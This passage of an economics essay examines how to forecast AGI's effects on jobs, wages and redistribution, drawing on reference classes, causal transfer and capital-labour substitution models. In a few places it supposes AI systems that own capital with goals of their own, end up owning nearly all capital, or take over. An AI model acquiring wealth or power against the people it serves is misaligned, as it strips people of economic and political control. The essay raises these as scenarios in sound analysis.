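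Hanson replied that it was unfair to accuse him of ending the conversation when he had spent so long taking part in it. He argued that the two views lie on a scale, and that arguments about the inner workings of a future AI depend on long chains of reasoning with little-tested abstractions. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's alternative, because a causal story about AGI, like a builder's schedule, can go wrong at any step, and its author may not notice.

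Research on forecasting gives Hanson some support. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. In a study that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group, first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave average ratings 20% lower. But the student study concerned grades, and Tetlock's findings come from tournaments on world events whose questions mostly resolved within about a year, so neither tests predictions for dates as distant as 2050.

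Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once urged others to take the outside view more often but later proposed dropping the term. People were using it to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, but that all of them gained credibility from Kahneman's experiments. Kokotajlo would keep most of the methods and call each by its own name.

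Critics of the proposal answered that most people still pay too little attention to past cases, and would probably replace a bad outside view with a worse inside view. One suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is always more than one. Yudkowsky doubted that new words would help, because people would call their chosen analogies reference classes. That seems likely, but a speaker who says "reference class" at least invites the question of which class and why.

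### Several classes at once

Freitas-Groff's answer to reference class tennis is to use several classes openly. Some will be more plausible than others, and the spread between their estimates shows how uncertain the forecast should be. A forecaster can also weight each class and vary the weights to see how the forecast changes. The table does this for the employment question, using invented weights and the earlier estimates of 20%, 0.5% and 50%.

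| Forecaster's view | Weight on three transformations | Weight on 200 inventions | Weight on the empty class | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one more invention | 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Undecided | 45% | 45% | 10% | 14% |
| AGI is unlike anything before | 10% | 10% | 80% | 42% |

Most of the difference between 2.5% and 42% comes from the weight on the empty class, so collecting more inventions would do little to settle the disagreement. The useful question is whether AGI would be different in a way that affects employment. Almost all of the 42% comes from the formula's starting assumption, so a pessimist cannot claim that history supports it.

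The averaging method also affects the result. With equal weights on 20% and 0.5%, an ordinary average gives about 10%, while a geometric average, the square root of the two multiplied together, gives about 3%. Freitas-Groff reports both. As with choosing a single precedent, the safeguard is to fix the classes, the weights and the definition of the outcome before counting.

A forecaster can also use different reference classes for different parts of a question. Firms adopting AI will face the same kinds of budget, management and regulatory constraints that slowed their adoption of electricity, so earlier technologies may be a fair guide to how fast AI spreads. They are a poorer guide to whether displaced workers find other jobs, because all of them left plenty of tasks that only people could do.

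Statistical models do not remove the difficulty. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on work, researchers have done little to test existing methods under conditions where the economy itself is changing. Kahneman and Tversky also recognised that forecasts pulled towards an average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. They found this acceptable because forecasters who try to spot exceptional cases raise many false alarms. A publisher loses little by missing one bestseller, but a government that planned only for the average past technology would have no plan for an economy without jobs. It cannot decide whether to make one by counting past cases. It would need to work out why employment recovered before and whether the same causes would still operate.

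## Economic theory on whether the old causes would still work

A cause that raised wages or led to redistribution in the past may have no effect in a different economy, even if historians have identified it correctly. Aid agencies have had this problem when they copied a project that succeeded in one country and it failed in another.

### Why a true finding may not travel

In Tamil Nadu, in southern India, a nutrition project gave young children extra food and taught their mothers how to feed them better. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then copied the project. After six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in areas without it, although carers in the project areas had learned more about nutrition.

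The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, traces the failure to how Bangladeshi families handled food. Many fed the child the project's food and gave the child's usual share to someone else. Men did the shopping, and the husband's mother often ran the kitchen when a young couple lived with her. Teaching mothers could improve children's meals only if mothers controlled the food.

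A policy also needs what Cartwright calls support factors, the other conditions required for it to work. Nutrition lessons, for example, don't help a family that has no food, so both projects supplied some. In Cartwright's simplest equation, the outcome for one person is a + bX + W, where a is a starting level, X is the policy, W covers the other causes, and b is the strength of the policy's effect. The value of b depends on the support factors and can be zero if one is missing, though people tend to treat it as a constant. A trial measures the average of b among the people who took part, so it can show that a policy works somewhere without showing that it will work for us. Similarly, a union's strike needs an employer who loses money when the members stop work.

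Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, add that researchers often describe the cause too concretely. Cartwright diagnoses the same problem in the Bangladesh project, where the food provided was often not extra food, although it had been in Tamil Nadu. The claim that strikes win concessions may also be too concrete. A more abstract claim, that people win concessions when they can stop production, might still hold after AGI if people found a way to stop machines.

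The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out in *External Validity* when a result from one population applies to another. In an invented example, a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment helps 20% of people under 50 and 40% of older people. If 30% of Los Angeles patients are over 50, the treatment helps 26% of patients there. If half of New York's patients are over 50, it should help 30% there. This adjustment is valid only if the treatment works the same way at each age in both cities, which the trial cannot show.

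The adjustment can also go wrong if researchers use a stand-in for the real cause. If the trial had recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, New Yorkers with the same skills might be much older or younger than trial participants, and would respond differently. The right to vote may similarly be a stand-in for labour leverage, since most people who gained schools and pensions as voters also had that leverage.

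Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. The unmarked mechanisms allow a result to carry over, so if every mechanism is marked, no result carries over. Someone who says that history is useless as a guide to AGI is therefore making the strong claim that no relevant mechanism would survive.

### The same growth in capital with opposite results

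Whether wages would keep up with output depends on a mechanism that economists can write as a formula. A production function gives the output an economy gets from its capital and labour. A standard one is

Y = (½K^θ + ½L^θ)^(1/θ)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and θ is a number that sets how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ). If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use about 20% more, it is 2.

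Suppose that capital and labour each start with half of all income, and that capital per worker then grows by a factor k. If each earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, labour's share becomes 1/(1 + k^θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, assumed constant. If capital per worker grows 16-fold, labour's share rises to 16/17, or 94%, when the elasticity is 0.5 (θ = −1). It falls to 1/5, or 20%, when the elasticity is 2 (θ = ½).

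| After capital per worker grows 16-fold | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| Output per worker, compared with the start | 1.9 times | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| Wages, compared with the start | 3.5 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| Capital income, compared with the start | 0.2 times | 4 times | 10 times |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, there are soon too few people to use extra machines, just as someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Machines then become cheap and workers valuable. When the elasticity is above 1, machines stay useful without many more workers, and their owners collect most of the gains.

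Most estimates of the elasticity have been below 1. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Labour's share still never came close to 94%, because inventions also made each worker more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers. The long record of wages recovering after mechanisation, including the end of the Engels' pause, therefore comes mostly from economies with a low elasticity, and is weak evidence about an economy where the elasticity is 2.

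The table also shows that wages rise in every case. A low labour share means that workers fall behind owners, but it does not by itself make them poorer than before. Wages would fall only with some further change, such as machines that do a whole job themselves and keep getting cheaper to run. Workers who compete with such machines can earn no more than the machines cost, as the history of working horses suggests.

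### Piketty's past and future

The best-known recent argument that the elasticity will change is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It begins with Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or some other shock interrupts the process. Piketty's model predicts that capital will take a growing share of income only if the elasticity is above 1, as Raval also explains in a chapter on the model.

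Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital's share of income has stayed between 20% and 40% in developed countries, and among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which would make little sense if machines could easily replace it. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a post defending Piketty, argues that the rate of profit stayed near 5% a year despite wide swings in the amount of capital, and that few critics try to explain this. Trammell and Patel offer explanations for a related puzzle in twentieth-century Britain and France, including heavy regulation of capital and the treatment of housing in the figures. Most of the evidence about the past supports them, though the dispute isn't quite settled.

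They expect Piketty to be right once robots and AI can do all the work. Income would then depend on who owns capital, which is distributed much less equally than wages. The Gini coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. For ownership of company shares, it is probably well over 0.9. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Many poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a modest house in Kansas City would earn little from an AI boom.

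Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They argue that redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts", because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all the investor's new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, and at a 100% return, after about a year. Land cannot move, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them would not be enough to contain inequality.

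### A share that falls but not to zero

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but calls a labour share of zero a knife-edge case. Unless machines can replace people perfectly, labour's share would fall to zero only if capital kept growing faster than labour income forever. But owners will keep adding machines only while the return covers wear and obsolescence plus the reward they want for saving.

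Suppose the elasticity is 2 and machines at first earn 20% of their cost each year. In the formula above, that return falls as capital per worker grows but never goes below 10%. Owners want 4% a year on top of the cost of replacing machines. If machines lose 5% of their value each year, owners need 9%, so they never stop adding machines and labour's share shrinks towards zero. If machines lose 8%, owners need 12%, so they stop when capital per worker has grown 25-fold, and labour's share settles at 17%.

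Fast progress in AI makes the second outcome more likely because last year's equipment becomes obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general.

Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers while production still depends on their work. In the example with an 8% loss, a yearly tax of 0.5% of each machine's value raises the return that owners need to 12.5%, and capital per worker grows only 16-fold. If wages began at 100, they reach 250 instead of 300. The tax raises 40 per worker, which is less than the 50 that each worker loses. This result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 4%. If they accepted less, owners would bear part of the tax. Trammell and Patel are mainly describing an economy where wages hardly matter, so there are few wages for a tax to reduce.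 Both sides could be right about different decades, in which case the timing of a capital tax would matter as much as its rate.

### Assumptions about consumers, preferences and property

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who has written about people gradually losing influence to AI, objects to the whole approach, arguing that economists usually check the assumptions they write down but overlook others that have always been true. Standard models assume that consumers are human, so in them all profit eventually goes to people who spend it, but an AI system that owned capital and had goals of its own would spend too.

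The models also assume that people have fairly stable preferences of their own. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants by coaxing, explaining consequences or choosing what the child sees, and very capable AI might have the same influence over adults. The models assume secure property rights too. A property right is often a database record that a state has decided to enforce, so assuming that owners will keep their property also requires an assumption about who holds power.

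Kulveit calculates that if a conclusion depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. This overstates the risk of error if the assumptions tend to be right or wrong together, or if the conclusion still holds when some of them are wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, similarly complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated.

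Some readers of Kulveit's argument replied that the main results do not depend on these assumptions. The formula for labour's share does not include consumers or preferences. If machines can replace people easily, labour's share falls whether the owners are human or not. Another reply was that the list comes down to two conditions: AI systems do what people want, and law, markets and democracy survive.

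Kulveit answered that it matters whose wishes the AI follows. A philanthropist could leave a fortune to a foundation run by AI, with orders to advance science and reinvest everything it earns. The AI would be doing what the philanthropist wanted, but no living person would receive the income.

The replies succeed on growth and labour's share, but they help much less with forecasting redistribution, which depends on who owns the capital and whether a state can make the owners share its income. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay made the same point more bluntly, predicting that AI systems would end up owning nearly all capital because they would have better information than any human investor. The heirs of today's rich would then have no more wealth to tax than anyone else.

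### Models of redistribution

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the main proposals with a single model. In its model, output depends on physical capital, such as chips and robots, and on thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Neither can easily replace the other, so the scarcer one earns most of the income. Once AI can do every essential task better than people, thinking becomes abundant, because companies can copy software onto any available chip. A growing share of income then goes to the owners of chips and robots, while the shares earned by workers and by AI software shrink towards zero.

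The survey ranks a "token tax", a tax on the use of AI models, as the least effective policy in the long run because it would tax the part of the economy whose share of income is vanishing. The table gives the survey's results for full automation and what a government would have to do to achieve them.

| Policy | Effect on inequality after full automation | What politics has to supply |
|---|---|---|
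| Basic income from a capital tax | Incomes become more equal, but ownership does not | A tax that capital cannot escape, and payments that grow with capital income |
| Universal basic capital | Incomes and ownership both become more equal | A large transfer of shares, and a ban on selling them |
| Permits to build chips and robots, with the revenue paid to citizens | Incomes become more equal, but ownership does not | An agreement between countries to limit building, and close monitoring |
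| Basic income from a consumption tax | Incomes become somewhat more equal | A tax that still works if AI systems use much of the output themselves |
| Basic income from a token tax | Almost none | A record of how much AI people use |

A basic income has to grow with the economy to remain a substantial share of average income. If it starts at a fifth of average income and stays fixed while incomes grow 10% a year, it will be worth about 2% of average income after 24 years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slow increases, and Alaska's legislators have already paid residents a smaller annual dividend than the formula in state law called for.

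The survey assumes that AI systems do what people want and do not take over. It also treats the tax rate as a number the modeller can choose, without explaining why a government would choose a high one. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote did explain such a choice, but it relied on a threat of revolution. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that once the rich no longer depend on other people's work, they would have no incentive to support a basic income and some incentive to undo public education. This argument resembles the intelligence curse. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and suggests that the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule, rather than any earlier wave of automation.

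Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that with some imagination a society could keep enough of that power widely shared to give people a say in the laws. The reader who predicted AI ownership objected that an engineered virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government that feared such attacks would also have a reason to tighten control over its population. Neither side has a precedent for its view, since every past state depended on people to run it.

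Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, recommends tracing a policy step by step and asking what each step needs and what could make it fail. A citizens' dividend after AGI would need profits that the government can tax, officials who can measure them, legislators who vote for the payment every year, and an office that can deliver it. The pandemic cheques are good evidence about delivery, and Alaska's dividend is good evidence about the vote, but neither shows that a government could tax a company that could move its machines abroad.

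### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to be transformative, but to spread over decades and remain a tool that people control. On this view, the old causes would still work, and the mechanisation of mills and farms would remain a good guide.

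The survey by Growiec and colleagues includes a scenario much like this. If AI remains a tool that needs people, AI's share of income rises for a while and then falls, and inequality returns towards its earlier level. The same thing eventually happens if AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others. Workers move into the remaining tasks, and their pay rises because everything else depends on those tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that labour-intensive services become relatively expensive as manufacturing gets more productive.

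Wages could therefore stay high even after AGI if the few tasks left to people were essential and buyers would not accept substitutes. Trammell and Patel reply that customers need only accept machine-made alternatives as human work becomes more expensive, so machines do not have to replace every footballer or violinist. The disagreement is partly about taste, and nobody yet knows how much extra people would pay for a human nurse if a robot were as good and cost a tenth as much.

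Growiec and colleagues note that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the speed of change, but we would also expect a slow start if AI eventually replaced most workers.

A normal technology could still cause upheaval. Carvalho points out that industrialisation destroyed traditional ways of life and brought threats of revolution, and that governments built welfare states to try to prevent one.

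Labour's share of income should eventually help show which account is right. If AI still needs people, that share should hold up as companies build more data centres and robots, and if it doesn't, the share should fall and keep falling. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share in American business outside farming has recently reached 44%, though the figure for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Machines replacing workers could cause a rise of that size, but so could greater market power or ordinary fluctuation.
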